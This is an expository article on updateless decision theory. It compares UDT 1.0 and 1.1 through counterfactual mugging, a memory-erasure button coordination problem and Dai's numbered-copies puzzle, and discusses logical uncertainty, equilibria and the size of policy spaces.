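# Priors and Logical Uncertainty in Updateless Decision Theory

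## What updateless decision theory asks of a prior

Updateless decision theory (UDT) says that a rational agent should do whatever is best according to its prior, the probability distribution it held before making any observations. In most theories of choice, the agent updates these probabilities as it learns and uses the updated ones to pick the best action. A UDT agent keeps using the original probabilities, and uses its observations only to identify which decision it is facing. Wei Dai proposed the theory in August 2009 on LessWrong, an online forum that became the main place for discussing it.

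Updateless decision theory (UDT) has two established rivals. Under evidential decision theory, an agent picks the action that would be the best news about how things will turn out, while under causal decision theory, it picks the action with the best effects. The two theories differ on what counts as a consequence of an action, but both use updated beliefs. In at least one problem, that alone leads both to a different choice from UDT's.

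### Counterfactual mugging

Omega, the usual name for a reliable predictor in these thought experiments, flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega works out whether the agent would have handed over the $10 on heads, and pays the agent $100 if so and nothing otherwise. The agent knows all of this, and the coin has landed heads, so Omega is now asking for the $10.

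The sums are those that Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, use. An agent that updates now gives heads a probability of 1. Paying gets it −$10, refusing gets it $0, and it refuses. A UDT agent leaves the coin at one half:

- paying: ½ × (−$10) + ½ × $100 = $45
- refusing: ½ × $0 + ½ × $0 = $0

So it pays, in a world where it will get nothing back.

The problem comes from *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009), where Omega asks for $100 if the coin lands tails, the prize for heads is $10,000, and the expected gain from paying is $4,950. Nesov rules out other reasons to pay. The agent will never meet Omega again, so it has no reputation to protect. It also learns of the offer only after the coin has landed. With advance notice, it could have signed a contract to forfeit $1,000 to a third party if it refused, and then even an updating agent would pay. Without notice,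 whether the agent pays depends only on how it makes decisions.

Readers immediately objected that the coin has already landed, and that paying cannot raise the chance of a prize that depended on it landing the other way. This is true, and defenders of paying can accept it. The usual reply in the comments was that an agent should want to be the sort that pays, since that sort does better on average, judged before the flip, and that being such an agent means actually paying when the coin lands on the bad side. But this assumes that a valuation made before the flip should still guide the choice after it, which is the point in dispute. UDT builds in that assumption, so the $45 will not persuade someone who rejects it.

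LessWrong's reference entry *Updateless Decision Theory* motivates the theory with the problem of dynamic inconsistency, in which an agent offered the chance to commit early strictly prefers a different choice from the one it will make in the moment. Causal and evidential agents refuse to pay Omega, though if asked beforehand they would see the value of agreeing to pay. (The entry assumes that the agent gives no weight to the possibility that it is itself Omega's simulation. If it does, both kinds of agent can end up paying.) The same inconsistency can arise without a predictor. Suppose Alice says she will hunt Bob down if he steals from her, and Bob steals something small. Carrying out the threat would now only hurt her, so a causal agent would let it go. On UDT it can be rational to follow through, provided that Bob was unlikely to steal from people who do, because Alice would then rarely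 have to carry out the threat. This verdict still depends on a probability that Alice held before the theft.

### Three rules of choice

An *observation* is all the information the agent has when it chooses, including its memories. An *action* is one of the options available to it given that observation. A *policy* assigns an action to every possible observation. An *instance* is one run of the agent's decision procedure, whether in a copy, in a simulation, in another branch or at another time. If Omega predicts by simulating, the mugging has two instances: the agent that faces the request on heads, and the simulated agent that Omega consults on tails. In *Another attempt to explain UDT*, the LessWrong writer cousin_it (2010) described the resulting attitude: "You're all your copies at once."

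Write *p* for the prior, *u* for the agent's utility and E for an expected value under *p*. Write π* for the policy the agent in fact has, so that π*(o) = a means "on observing o, I do a". The three rules are then:

- Evidential decision theory: choose the action a that maximises E(u | o, a).
- UDT 1.0: on observing o, choose the action a that maximises E(u | π*(o) = a).
- UDT 1.1: choose the policy π that maximises E(u | π* = π), then do whatever π lists for o.

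An evidential agent calculates the expected utility of an action given what it has observed and given that it takes that action. A UDT 1.0 agent doesn't condition on the observation, which stays in the formula only to label the table entry being evaluated and doesn't change any probabilities. A UDT 1.1 agent evaluates whole tables instead of individual entries. In the mugging, paying has an expected value of −$10 under the evidential rule and $45 under both versions of UDT.

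An agent that doesn't update on its observations can still use them as evidence, as an example in Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) shows. An urn holds five red and five white balls, which are drawn one at a time without replacement. Before each draw the agent states a probability that the next ball is red, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that comes up. The agent's table has an entry for "one ball drawn so far, and it was red". That entry affects the score only in orderings that begin with red, and in four ninths of those the second ball is also red. The average score over all orderings is therefore highest when the entry is 4/9, the same probability that updating would give. A UDT agent behaves differently from an updating one only when its answer at one observation affects worlds where it observes something else, as it does in Omega's offer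 but not in the urn example.

Dai's 2009 proposal was UDT 1.0, though the post did not yet use that name, according to the *Timeline of decision theory*. Dai offered it as a synthesis of ideas then circulating on the forum. Eliezer Yudkowsky, LessWrong's founder, had by then announced a "timeless decision theory" but had not published the details. UDT 1.1 followed in February 2010, after Dai noticed that the first version could go wrong in self-coordination problems, where the payoff depends on the combination of choices made by several instances of the agent. The mugging does not distinguish the two versions, because the agent has a decision to make after only one of the possible observations.

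### Logical uncertainty

Nobody has computed the digit of pi in the 10^100th decimal place. The definition of pi determines that digit, and no experiment would help anyone find it. A person betting on whether it is a 7 would still sensibly treat the chance as about one in ten. This is logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows but that one has not worked out. Demski and colleagues prefer the term "computational uncertainty", which makes the source of the uncertainty clearer.

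Standard probability theory does not allow uncertainty about logical facts such as this digit. A coherent distribution gives every logical truth a probability of 1, so the correct digit should have had probability 1 from the start and the other nine should have had 0. No agent with finite computing power can meet this standard. Dai called the handling of such uncertainty an open problem and used a placeholder, a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that supplies the agent with beliefs by some unspecified method. Demski and colleagues start from logical inductors, algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical statements and improve them over time, and report that these do not yet support a suitable version of UDT.

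Updateless decision theory needs logical uncertainty because the agent's own action is a logical fact, like a distant digit of pi. Suppose the agent is a program S and its observation is the input X. What S returns on X follows from the code, just as the digit follows from the definition of pi. The agent cannot find out what S returns by running S, because it is already running S. Dai dismisses "Run S" as an answer for the related reason that the question was what S ought to be in the first place.

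Suppose an agent is comparing the expected utilities of paying and refusing, and will in fact refuse. Then "I pay" is false in the same way as a wrong claim about a digit of pi, and a prior that already contained all of mathematics would give it probability 0. Calculating expected utility conditional on a statement involves dividing by the statement's probability, which here would be zero. The agent therefore could not assign a value to paying or compare it with refusing. Demski and colleagues answer that π*(o) = a should be read as a sentence in the agent's own internal language, something like "I do a". As long as the agent does not know the details of its own policy, the sentence is neither a contradiction nor a tautology, and the agent can reason from it. This kind of deliberation requires the agent to be ignorant about itself, and the prior has to give every option under consideration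 nonzero probability.

The formula that defines π* mentions π*, but Demski and colleagues point out that quines, programs that can refer to their own source code, resolve this circularity. The agent also need not be wholly ignorant of what it will do. LessWrong compares it to a person who knows that they are unlikely to walk straight into a wall at the next opportunity. The agent has this knowledge before it decides and uses it in calculating its decision. An older version of the forum's entry, *Updateless decision theory*, even presented this as the purpose of the theory. According to that version, causal decision theory models the agent's choice as if nothing influenced it, whereas the agent ought to be part of the world it is reasoning about. An agent that includes itself in its world model will have beliefs about its own actions.

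### Three jobs for one distribution

The rules above use a single symbol, *p*, to weigh possible worlds, weigh unproved mathematical statements, and predict the agent's other choices. Dai's original design separates some of these roles. Its agent has a list of programs, each of which might be the world it lives in, and cares about how they run. If the agent's preferences about one program do not depend on what happens in another, a weight and a utility for each program can represent those preferences. A separate component, the mathematical intuition, gives probabilities for how the programs would run if S returned a given output.

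*Possible worlds.* A commenter under Nesov's post imagined a second being, No-mega, who asks for nothing and pays those who would have refused Omega. If No-mega pays $100, and the prior gives probability q to meeting No-mega and 1 − q to meeting Omega, then a policy of paying Omega is worth 45(1 − q) dollars and a policy of refusing is worth 100q. Paying is therefore better only while q is below 9/29, or about 31%. (Another reader reached the same threshold in the comments, with both sums a tenth of the size.) An agent that updates on meeting Omega can ignore No-mega, but a UDT agent has to count what refusing would have earned in the worlds where No-mega turned up. Some readers took this as a reason for not committing either way, and others replied that a being like No-mega is much less likely than Omega once Omega is known to exist. That reply depends on the value of q, which UDT itself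 does not supply.

An updateless agent needs probabilities for unproved mathematical claims, because Omega's forecast is the output of a program that the agent may be unable to trace to the end. Let r be the probability that Omega forecasts payment if the agent pays, and s the probability that it does so if the agent refuses. Paying is worth −5 + 50r dollars and refusing is worth 50s, so the agent pays if r exceeds s by more than 0.1. With Nesov's larger stakes, which Dai also uses, the gap need only exceed 0.01. Dai wrote only that the gap must be sufficiently large and left it to the agent's mathematical intuition to supply one. An agent whose prior treats Omega's program as unrelated to the agent's choice assigns r and s the same value and refuses to pay, even though it follows UDT exactly.

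*The agent's other choices.* Strictly speaking these are more unproved mathematics. They deserve separate treatment because the agent is in the middle of producing them, and because a UDT 1.0 agent cannot do without some view of them. Suppose that there is a second observation o′ at which it also has to choose. The value it puts on doing a at o is then an average over what it might do at o′:

E(u | π*(o) = a) = Σ p(π*(o′) = a′ | π*(o) = a) × E(u | π*(o) = a and π*(o′) = a′)

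where the sum runs over the actions a′ available at o′. The second factor on the right is about payoffs, and the rules of the problem may well fix it. The first is the agent's belief about its own other choice, and about how that choice varies with this one. Under UDT 1.1 the factor disappears, since a whole policy already includes the entry for o′. Under UDT 1.0 it can decide which action comes out on top.

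The definition of the theory puts almost no limits on that factor. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) restates both versions in exact symbols and defines the mathematical intuition as a function M, which takes an input, an output and a set of histories for the world programs, and returns a probability. The only conditions are that M is never negative and that its values add up to 1 for each input and output. Two agents can therefore want the same things, give the same weights to the same worlds and apply the same rule, and still act differently because each expects something different of itself.

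## How beliefs about one's other choices decide the outcome

Demski and colleagues describe a thought experiment in which a UDT 1.0 agent loses money because of what it expects itself to do. An experimenter asks the agent to press either a red button or a green button. After the agent presses one, the experimenter erases its memory of doing so, tells it that this is its second time facing the choice, and asks it to press again. The agent gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing if it presses one of each. The experimenter explains all this beforehand and doesn't erase the agent's memory of the explanation, so the agent knows the payoffs both times.

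Pressing green twice is best. There is no opponent, and both instances have the same goal. A UDT 1.0 agent may still press red twice, depending on its prior.

### Choosing one press at a time

The agent's policy has one entry for the first try and another for the second, and UDT 1.0 fills them in separately. Whichever try the agent is at, pressing green pays only if the other press is also green, and pressing red pays only if the other press is also red. The two options are therefore worth:

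- green: $10 × P(other green | this green)
- red: $5 × P(other red | this red)

The agent presses green if the first figure is larger.

At the second try, pressing green cannot change an earlier red press, and the formula does not assume that it can. The conditional probability measures what a green press would indicate about the other press, much as a symptom indicates a disease. UDT shares this view of consequences with evidential decision theory, according to LessWrong's entry on UDT. The entry quotes the decision theorist Nate Soares, who recalls that Dai was holding out for an account of untaken actions based on conditioning a logically uncertain distribution in this way.

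The simplest prior treats the two presses as independent. Let g be the probability it assigns to the other instance pressing green. Pressing green is then worth 10g dollars and pressing red is worth 5(1 − g) dollars, so the agent presses green if g is above 1/3. For example, if g is 40%, green is worth $4 and red $3, so the agent presses green. If g is 30%, green is worth $3 and red $3.50, so it presses red.

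The threshold of 1/3 comes from the payoffs. For prizes of G and R, it is R/(G + R), so raising the green prize to $100 would lower it to 1/21, a little under 5%. A larger green prize makes a pessimistic prior less likely to matter, but no finite prize lowers the threshold to zero.

The agent may do even worse if its prior gives green different probabilities at the two tries. Suppose the presses are independent under the prior, with a 50% chance of green at the first try and a 20% chance at the second. The first instance expects a red press later, so it values red at $4 and green at $2, and presses red. The second instance thinks the earlier press was equally likely to be green or red, so it values green at $5 and red at $2.50, and presses green. The agent gets nothing, although each instance followed the rule correctly.

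### The same forecast can lead to either button

It is strange for the agent to believe in independence, since both instances run the same program on nearly the same input. Dropping that belief can reverse the choice even if the forecast for each press stays the same. For example, two priors could both give green a 10% chance at each try and still lead to different choices.

Under the first prior, the presses are independent. Green is worth $10 × 0.1 = $1 and red is worth $5 × 0.9 = $4.50, so the agent presses red.

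The second prior assigns probability 0.09 to green twice, 0.89 to red twice, and 0.01 to each of the two mismatches. Green still has a 10% chance on each press (0.09 + 0.01). But if this press is green, the other is green with probability 0.09/0.10 = 0.9, which makes green worth $9. If this press is red, the other is red with probability 0.89/0.90, or about 0.989, which makes red worth about $4.94. So the agent presses green, even though it had thought this unlikely.

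How strong does the connection have to be? Write ρ for the correlation between the presses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always match. It is negative if they tend to differ. When green has the same chance g at each try:

- P(other green | this green) = g + ρ(1 − g)
- P(other red | this red) = 1 − g + ρg

Putting these into the rule shows that, for g below one half, the agent presses green if

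ρ > (1 − 3g) / (2 − 3g).

At g = 0.1 the correlation has to exceed 7/17, or about 0.41, and the second prior has a correlation of about 0.89. This threshold rises as g gets smaller, but it never exceeds one half. An agent that believes the correlation is above one half will therefore press green as long as it gives green any chance at all.

The right-hand side is zero at the earlier threshold, g = 1/3, and negative above it. An agent with a favourable forecast can therefore still press red if it expects its two presses to differ. For example, with g = 0.4 and ρ = −0.5, green is worth $1 and red is worth $2. An agent that thinks its choices are correlated cannot decide just by checking whether its forecast is above 1/3.

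### When the two tries look the same

An agent certain that its presses would match would value green at $10 and red at $5, so it would press green. Demski and colleagues point out in a footnote that UDT 1.0 always presses green if the two choices are observationally identical. In their version, the agent knows that it is on its second try. Without that information, the two instances would have the same observation.

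This works because the policy then has a single entry for both tries, so "on observing this, I press green" describes both presses. There is no separate choice to predict, so green is worth $10 and red $5 under any prior that gives both options some probability.

So telling the agent which try it is on can cost it $5, even though the payoffs are the same on both tries. The information splits one entry into two, and the agent now needs a belief about how the two entries are related.

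A similar question came up in the discussion of cousin_it's *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium* (2018). Alice and Bob are in separate rooms, each with buttons numbered 1 and 2. They each win $100 if both press 1, $200 if both press 2, and nothing if they press different buttons. The prizes are again in a ratio of two to one, so a player who treats the other's choice as independent expects to win more by pressing 2 only if they think the other has more than a 1/3 chance of pressing 2.

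cousin_it thought UDT 1.0 could solve this game. On cousin_it's reading, the agent looks for provable facts about what it would get if all its instances with a given observation took a certain action. If Alice and Bob are two such instances, it is easy to prove that pressing 2 yields $200. A commenter replied that UDT 1.0 was solving the game through assumptions about how the players' actions correlate, and that no one had proposed a mechanism that would systematically produce those beliefs.

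I would be possible for both to be right about different versions of the game.

If Alice and Bob run the same program and have identical observations, their actions match without any further assumption. If their rooms have different wallpaper, each has to form a belief about what the other does on seeing the other wallpaper. cousin_it accepted that the analysis could change if agents used uncertain beliefs instead of proofs, and thought the only way to find out was to formalise Dai's "mathematical intuition".

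### The $10 or $20 coin

LessWrong's entry describes a problem with the same structure. Someone flips a coin, shows the result to a UDT 1.0 agent, and asks it to choose between $10 and $20. They also simulate what the agent would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way, and give it nothing if the two choices differ. Here too, the agent can choose $10, depending on its prior.

The two instances are now in different branches instead of at different times. Suppose the coin has landed heads. The options are worth:

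- $20: $20 × P($20 on tails | $20 on heads)
- $10: $10 × P($10 on tails | $10 on heads)

Every sum is twice the corresponding sum in the button problem, so an agent that treats its answers as independent again needs a probability above 1/3 before it will choose the larger sum. With a 10% forecast and independent answers, the $20 option is worth $2 and the $10 option is worth $9. With the correlated prior from the button problem, the $20 option is worth $18 and the $10 option is worth about $9.89.

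The probability of heads does not appear in these calculations because matching answers pay the same whichever way the coin lands. An evidential agent that had updated on seeing heads would reach the same figures, as long as seeing heads did not change its beliefs about its own policy. So the trouble comes from valuing one entry of the policy at a time, not from refusing to update. UDT 1.1 compares whole policies, so it always takes the $20.

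### Beliefs that make themselves true

In the earlier button example, one agent gives green an independent 10% chance at each try. Both instances of this agent press red, and it gets $5. Its prior gave this result a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, so the forecast was good.

The correlated prior does much worse by that standard. It gave pressing green twice a probability of only 9%, but it leads the agent to do so and get $10. A third prior treats the presses as independent and gives green a 90% chance on each. Under this prior, green has an expected value of $9 and red $0.50, so the agent again presses green twice.

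| Prior | Agent presses | Probability given to that result | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green 10%, independent | Red twice | 81% | $5 |
| Green 10%, correlated | Green twice | 9% | $10 |
| Green 90%, independent | Green twice | 81% | $10 |

Someone choosing between these priors by accuracy would reject the correlated one, even though an agent using it earns the full $10. Two other priors would then tie for accuracy, although an agent earns $5 with one and $10 with the other.

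Repeating the experiment would not break the tie. Suppose a designer runs it many times and adjusts each prior to fit the results. The agent that started at 10% becomes almost certain that it will press red, and the agent that started at 90% becomes almost certain that it will press green. Both forecasts improve, but neither agent has a reason to change what it does.

The first agent knows from the experimenter's explanation that pressing green twice pays $10. It never learns whether the other instance would also have pressed green if this one had. Its results contain only red presses, so they give no evidence about the one probability that could make green attractive.

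An occasional random green press would not help either. If one instance presses green at random while the other presses red as usual, the agent gets nothing, as it expected from its prior. Suppose each instance independently presses green at random in 1% of runs. When one instance presses green, the other will also press green only 1% of the time, so a designer who used that frequency would value green at 10 cents.

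The agent has arguably still made a mistake. Both instances apply the same rule to the same prior, and the prior treats the two tries alike, so if deliberation had favoured green at one try, it would presumably have favoured green at the other. On this view, the agent is right that both presses will be red, but wrong to think that the other press would probably stay red if this one were green. A random press does not test that belief, because it bypasses the deliberation that the two instances share. Deliberation never produces a green press, so the agent has no direct evidence about what the other press would be if it did. This problem becomes severe as the probability of green approaches zero.

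### Two equilibria

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. If the two instances in the button problem count as players, both choosing green is one equilibrium and both choosing red is another. When both choose red, an instance that switches to green alone reduces the payoff from $5 to nothing.

The stag hunt has the same pair of outcomes. Two hunters each choose to hunt either a stag, which they can catch only together, or a hare, which either can catch alone. If a stag is worth 10 to each hunter and a hare is worth 5, both hunting stag and both hunting hare are equilibria. A commenter on *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium* compared UDT 1.0 to players who decide unilaterally and end up in the poorer equilibrium, and said that it is possible to fail at the stag hunt this way.

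The comparison is inexact because hunting hare is safe and pressing red is not. With these numbers, a hunter needs to think the other is more than 1/2 likely to hunt stag, whereas the agent needs a probability of only 1/3 for green. The hunters may also have different interests, but the commenter did not think this was essential and usually imagined them sharing a utility function.

In some games, far fewer beliefs lead to a bad choice. In another of cousin_it's examples, an experimenter tells Alice and Bob which button to press. Both win $500 if both obey, $100 if only one does, and nothing if neither does. Obeying guarantees at least $100, and disobeying brings at most $100. A player who compares expected payoffs will therefore prefer to obey, unless they are certain that the other will do the opposite of whatever they do, in which case both options bring $100. The button problem, by contrast,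 is vulnerable to bad beliefs because each button is the best response to itself.

Aumann and Brandenburger (1995) show in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* that two players' beliefs form an equilibrium if each player knows the payoffs, knows that the other is rational, and knows what the other expects. These conditions do not determine which equilibrium the players will be in. Two instances that expect red and know this about each other meet the conditions, and so do two that expect green.

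Aumann and Brandenburger also interpret a player's mixed strategy as the other players' uncertainty about what that player will do, so nobody has to choose at random. The button problem has a third, mixed equilibrium, in which each instance assigns a 1/3 probability to the other pressing green. Both buttons then have an expected value of about $3.33, and a small change in that probability in either direction makes one button better than the other.

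These equilibria leave out the correlation that led to choosing green under the second 10% prior. According to *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), the usual test of a best response ignores the evidence that a player's deviation would provide about the other players, even when their actions are correlated. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's dependency equilibrium takes that evidence into account. As *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) restates the definition, every action with positive probability must maximise the player's expected utility conditional on taking that action. *Dependency Equilibria Extending Nash Equilibria to Entangled Belief Systems* calls beliefs that allow this dependence between players' choices "entangled".

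Neither of the 10% priors meets Spohn's condition for a dependency equilibrium. The independent one gives green some chance even though green is worth only $1, and the correlated one gives red a 90% chance even though red is worth about half as much as green. The condition still allows the agent to be certain that it will press red both times, as long as it thinks a green press would be matched at most half the time. It also allows priors under which the buttons are worth the same. For instance, with a 10% chance of green and a correlation of exactly 7/17, both are worth about $4.71.

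Perhaps the agent could reach the better equilibrium through practice. Demski's *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019) observes that most accounts of how agents arrive at an equilibrium rely on repeating the game, in reality or in the players' imagination. The imagined version is called fictitious play. In its simplest form, each instance predicts the other's next choice from its past ones and picks the best response.

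Suppose each instance starts as though it had seen one green press and nine red ones. It presses red, and the share of green falls from 1/10 to 1/11, then to 1/12, and so on. If it starts with four green presses and six red ones, it presses green, and the share rises from 4/10 to 5/11 and then to 6/12. The agent ends up with an accurate forecast in both cases, but it presses green only if the starting share of green was above 1/3.

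## Choosing a whole policy at once

In the button problem, a strong enough correlation between the two presses leads a UDT 1.0 agent to press the better button. Correlation doesn't help in a problem that Dai posed in 2010. Omega copies an agent, numbers the copies 1 and 2, and tells each copy its number. Each copy then chooses option A or B without communicating with the other. Each gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing if they choose the same option.

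Anyone who can give instructions before the copying can solve the task easily by telling copy 1 to take A and copy 2 to take B. Dai had assumed that UDT 1.0 would arrive at such arrangements without searching through whole policies, and the numbered copies were his counterexample to that assumption.

### Dai's argument

Copy 1 has to work out what its choice would imply about copy 2, which runs the same program on a different input. Dai reasons as follows:

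1. Choosing A implies either that copy 2 chooses A or that it chooses B.
2. Nothing in the problem distinguishes A from B. So if choosing A implies a match, choosing B does too, and if choosing A implies a mismatch, so does choosing B.
3. If the choices match, both options are worth nothing, and neither copy gets anything.
4. If the choices are opposite, both options are worth $10. Copy 1 is indifferent and might as well choose A.
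5. Copy 2 goes through the same reasoning and also chooses A, so again neither copy gets anything.

Step 5 assumes that both copies break ties the same way, which is natural if they run the same program. If each flipped its own fair coin, they would choose differently half the time and get $5 each on average. A rule such as "when indifferent, take A if your number is odd" would earn the full $10, but that rule is already a small policy, and someone has to choose it with both copies in mind.

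Nesov thought Dai was wrong to assume symmetry and leave out probabilities. An agent that cannot prove what its other copy will do should assign probabilities to that copy's choice, and these need not treat A and B alike. Dai replied that something in the algorithm would then have to treat A and B differently, and he could find nothing in UDT 1.0 that did. Probabilities alone do not remove the tie. Suppose the prior gives a 70% chance that the choices will differ if copy 1 takes A. If the prior treats the options alike, it gives the same 70% chance if copy 1 takes B, and both options have an expected value of $7.

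### Four policies and a tie

A UDT 1.1 agent sets its number aside and first compares whole policies. There are four:

| Copy 1 takes | Copy 2 takes | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

Two policies tie for best, and the copies have to choose the same one. If copy 1 followed the third row and copy 2 the fourth, both would take A. Dai's agent picks the third row, and both copies make this choice because they run the same program. Each copy then looks up its own entry, so copy 1 takes A and copy 2 takes B.

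Identical tie-breaking ruined the UDT 1.0 agent but helps the UDT 1.1 agent succeed, because the copies need the same policy even though they need different actions. They can count on getting the same policy because, in McAllister's formal statement of UDT 1.1, the calculation that finds the best one does not use the input. His definition refers only to the mapping with the highest expected utility, so a designer has to add an order for choosing between equally good mappings.

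Any order will do, provided the copies share it. *Rationality As Conformity* (Hosni and Paris, 2005) considers agents that have no such order. Each must pick the same option as a like-minded agent it cannot contact. In one example, the options are five rows, each with four digits that are either 0 or 1. The rows are in no particular order, and the other agent may have received them with the columns rearranged, so a rule like "take the row with a 1 only in the last column" is useless. Only the row of all ones looks the same under every rearrangement of the columns, so both agents can identify it. The two winning policies in Dai's problem cannot be told apart in this way, because swapping the names A and B turns each into the other. Copies that did not share names for their options would have no common way to break the tie.

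The tie is not the whole difficulty, though. cousin_it suggested a variant in which both copies prefer one of the winning arrangements. Suppose they get $12 each if copy 1 takes A and copy 2 takes B, and $10 each if they do the reverse. UDT 1.1 now has a single best policy and needs no tie-breaking. A UDT 1.0 agent can still get nothing. If its prior treats the choices as independent and gives each copy a 40% chance of taking A, the options are worth:

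- copy 1: $12 × 0.6 = $7.20 for A, and $10 × 0.4 = $4 for B
- copy 2: $10 × 0.6 = $6 for A, and $12 × 0.4 = $4.80 for B

Both copies take A. If the chance were 50% instead of 40%, copy 1 would take A and copy 2 would take B, and they would collect the $12.

### Can a better prior rescue UDT 1.0?

In *UDT agents as deontologists*, McAllister takes the standpoint of someone building a UDT agent, who has to fix the agent's probabilities in advance. The agent then does whatever a fixed function rates highest, like a person who follows a moral rule regardless of the consequences. In the comments, McAllister applied this view to the numbered copies and described a UDT 1.0 agent that gets the $10. Copy 1 is certain that copy 2 will take B whatever copy 1 does, so it takes A. Copy 2 is likewise certain that copy 1 will take A, so it takes B, and both predictions are correct.

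The copies can coordinate even if they are uncertain what each will do. Suppose they share a prior that gives copy 1 a 60% chance of taking A and copy 2 a 60% chance of taking B, independently. Copy 1 then expects $6 from A and $4 from B, and copy 2 expects the reverse. So copy 1 takes A, copy 2 takes B, and each gets $10. If the probabilities were 51%, the expected values would be $5.10 and $4.90, and the copies would make the same choices.

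Adding correlation shows what is doing the work. Let p be the probability that copy 1 takes A, and also the probability that copy 2 takes B. Let r be the correlation between those two events, so that r = 1 means the choices always differ. For copy 1, the options are worth:

- A: $10 × (p + r(1 − p))
- B: $10 × (1 − p + rp)

The gap between them is $10 × (2p − 1)(1 − r). A prior that treats A and B alike has p = ½, which makes the gap zero whatever the correlation and produces Dai's tie. If p is above ½, copy 1 takes A unless r is exactly 1, and by the same calculation copy 2 takes B. Correlation could make up for a bad forecast in the button problem, but here it only shrinks the gap, so the agent depends entirely on its prior leaning one way for copy 1 and the other way for copy 2. If the prior gave both copies an independent 60% chance of taking A, each would take B to avoid matching the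 other, and neither would get anything.

Nesov called McAllister's solution cheating because McAllister had picked the choices he wanted and then written them into the agent's beliefs. Nesov pointed out that the same method would yield an agent that acts correctly in any given problem, or one that makes the worst possible choice.

McAllister tried to answer this by finding conditions on the beliefs that do not mention the right answer. He proposed three. The agent should be certain what would follow from each option, it should get the payoff it expects, and its beliefs about the untaken option should also hold up: if someone reached in and changed one copy's output, leaving the other copy alone, the result should be what the agent predicted. Copy 1 can have four combinations of beliefs:

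| If copy 1 takes A, copy 2 takes | If copy 1 takes B, copy 2 takes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| B | B | Passes: copy 1 takes A, copy 2 takes B |
| A | A | Passes: copy 1 takes B, copy 2 takes A |
| B | A | Fails: changing copy 1's output would not change copy 2's |
| A | B | Fails: copy 1 expects nothing but gets $10 |

Both combinations that pass earn the $10, so nothing decides between them. This did not satisfy Nesov, because an agent with no grounds for preferring one combination should not be certain of either. He thought of the mathematical intuition, the component that supplies the agent's logical beliefs, as a general algorithm. The designer chooses the algorithm but not the beliefs it computes for each problem. Nesov allowed that the algorithm might detect something that produced a slight bias, perhaps enough to solve the problem, since the inputs 1 and 2 are different. But an accidental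 bias could just as easily push both copies towards the same option.

Dai doubted that McAllister had met the objection, and asked whether his conditions would extend to games between agents with different preferences. The conditions are already inadequate for a single agent. In the button problem of Demski and colleagues, suppose the agent is certain that its other press is red, whatever it does now. It presses red twice and gets $5, as it expected. If someone changed one press to green, it would get nothing, also as it expected. Its beliefs meet all three conditions, but it gets $5 less than it could have. McAllister's conditions pick out equilibria, which is enough in Dai's problem because both equilibria pay the same. McAllister himself was not optimistic that the approach would work in general.

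McAllister showed that UDT 1.0 can solve the problem, since nothing in its definition rules out the beliefs he gave his agent. Dai's argument establishes only that reasoning about correlation cannot distinguish the two options if the prior treats them alike, and that UDT 1.0 does not require any other prior.

UDT 1.1 also has something arbitrary in it, the order in which it ranks equally good policies. Unlike McAllister's beliefs, which had to suit the game, this order doesn't put the solution in by hand, because a designer can fix it before knowing anything about the problems the agent will face, and any order would have worked.

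### Self-confirming linkings

*Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2017) offers another test for beliefs about how agents' choices are related. Armstrong defines a linking as any restriction on the combinations of choices that two agents could make. A linking is self-confirming if two agents who both believe it make choices that fit it.

He illustrates this with the prisoner's dilemma. In the usual version, two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Suppose both players believe that they will choose alike. Each then compares 3 for cooperating with 1 for defecting, so both cooperate and the belief is true. If they instead believe that they will choose oppositely, each compares 0 for cooperating with 5 for defecting. Both then defect, which makes the belief false.

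Dai's copies want to make opposite choices, but if they believe they will, they are indifferent and both take A. If they believe they will choose alike, they are also indifferent and both take A, which makes the belief true but leaves them with nothing.

A more specific linking, in which copy 1 takes A and copy 2 takes B, is self-confirming and earns each copy $10. The reverse linking does the same, so the copies have to adopt the same one, which is the tie-breaking problem again. In Armstrong's anthropic decision theory, which he describes as a version of UDT for agents unsure which observer they are, an agent adopts a self-confirming linking with any other agent that would do the same. He says the theory is incomplete without an agreed method for dividing the gains between agents who differ, and he assumes that one exists. Dai's identical copies have no gains to divide, but they would still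 need a rule for choosing between the two linkings.

Armstrong's test rules out some beliefs that are accurate until the agent relies on them. In one example, an experimenter tosses a fair coin and wakes an agent once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails. She never remembers an earlier waking. Each time, she can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. She cares only about the total raised for some cause, and she would buy twice on tails and once on heads, so any price below about 67p is worth paying. Now suppose that at each waking there is an independent 50% chance that she likes the coupon's colour and values it at an extra 5p. According to Armstrong, if the price is between about 67p and 72p, she will not buy at either waking, so her decisions match. But if she assumed they would match, then at 70p she would buy when she liked the colour and refuse when she didn't,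 and her decisions would sometimes differ.

The test still does not guarantee a good outcome. Armstrong notes that causal decision theory can be seen as accepting a self-confirming linking, in which the other agent maximises its utility as if the two decisions were independent. In the button problem, if two instances each treat the other's press as independent of their own and probably red, both will press red.

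### The number of policies

An agent with m actions and n possible observations has mⁿ policies. Dai's problem has four policies. With two options and ten numbered copies, it would have 1,024, and with a hundred copies, about 10³⁰.

The number of possible observations also grows quickly, because each one includes everything the agent remembers. Suppose an agent sees one of two signals at each of ten steps, remembers them all, and chooses between two actions after each. It could have any of 2,046 different memories (2 after one step, 4 after two, and so on up to 1,024). A policy chooses an action for each memory, so there are 2 to the power of 2,046 policies, a number with 616 digits. A UDT 1.0 agent going through the same ten steps would evaluate only twenty actions, two at each step, though each comparison depends on what it expects itself to do in other situations.

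In general, an agent must search every policy to find the best one, because an environment could reward exactly one and punish the rest. The agent can search fewer only if the environment has helpful structure, for example if the value of each action does not depend on what the agent does at other observations.

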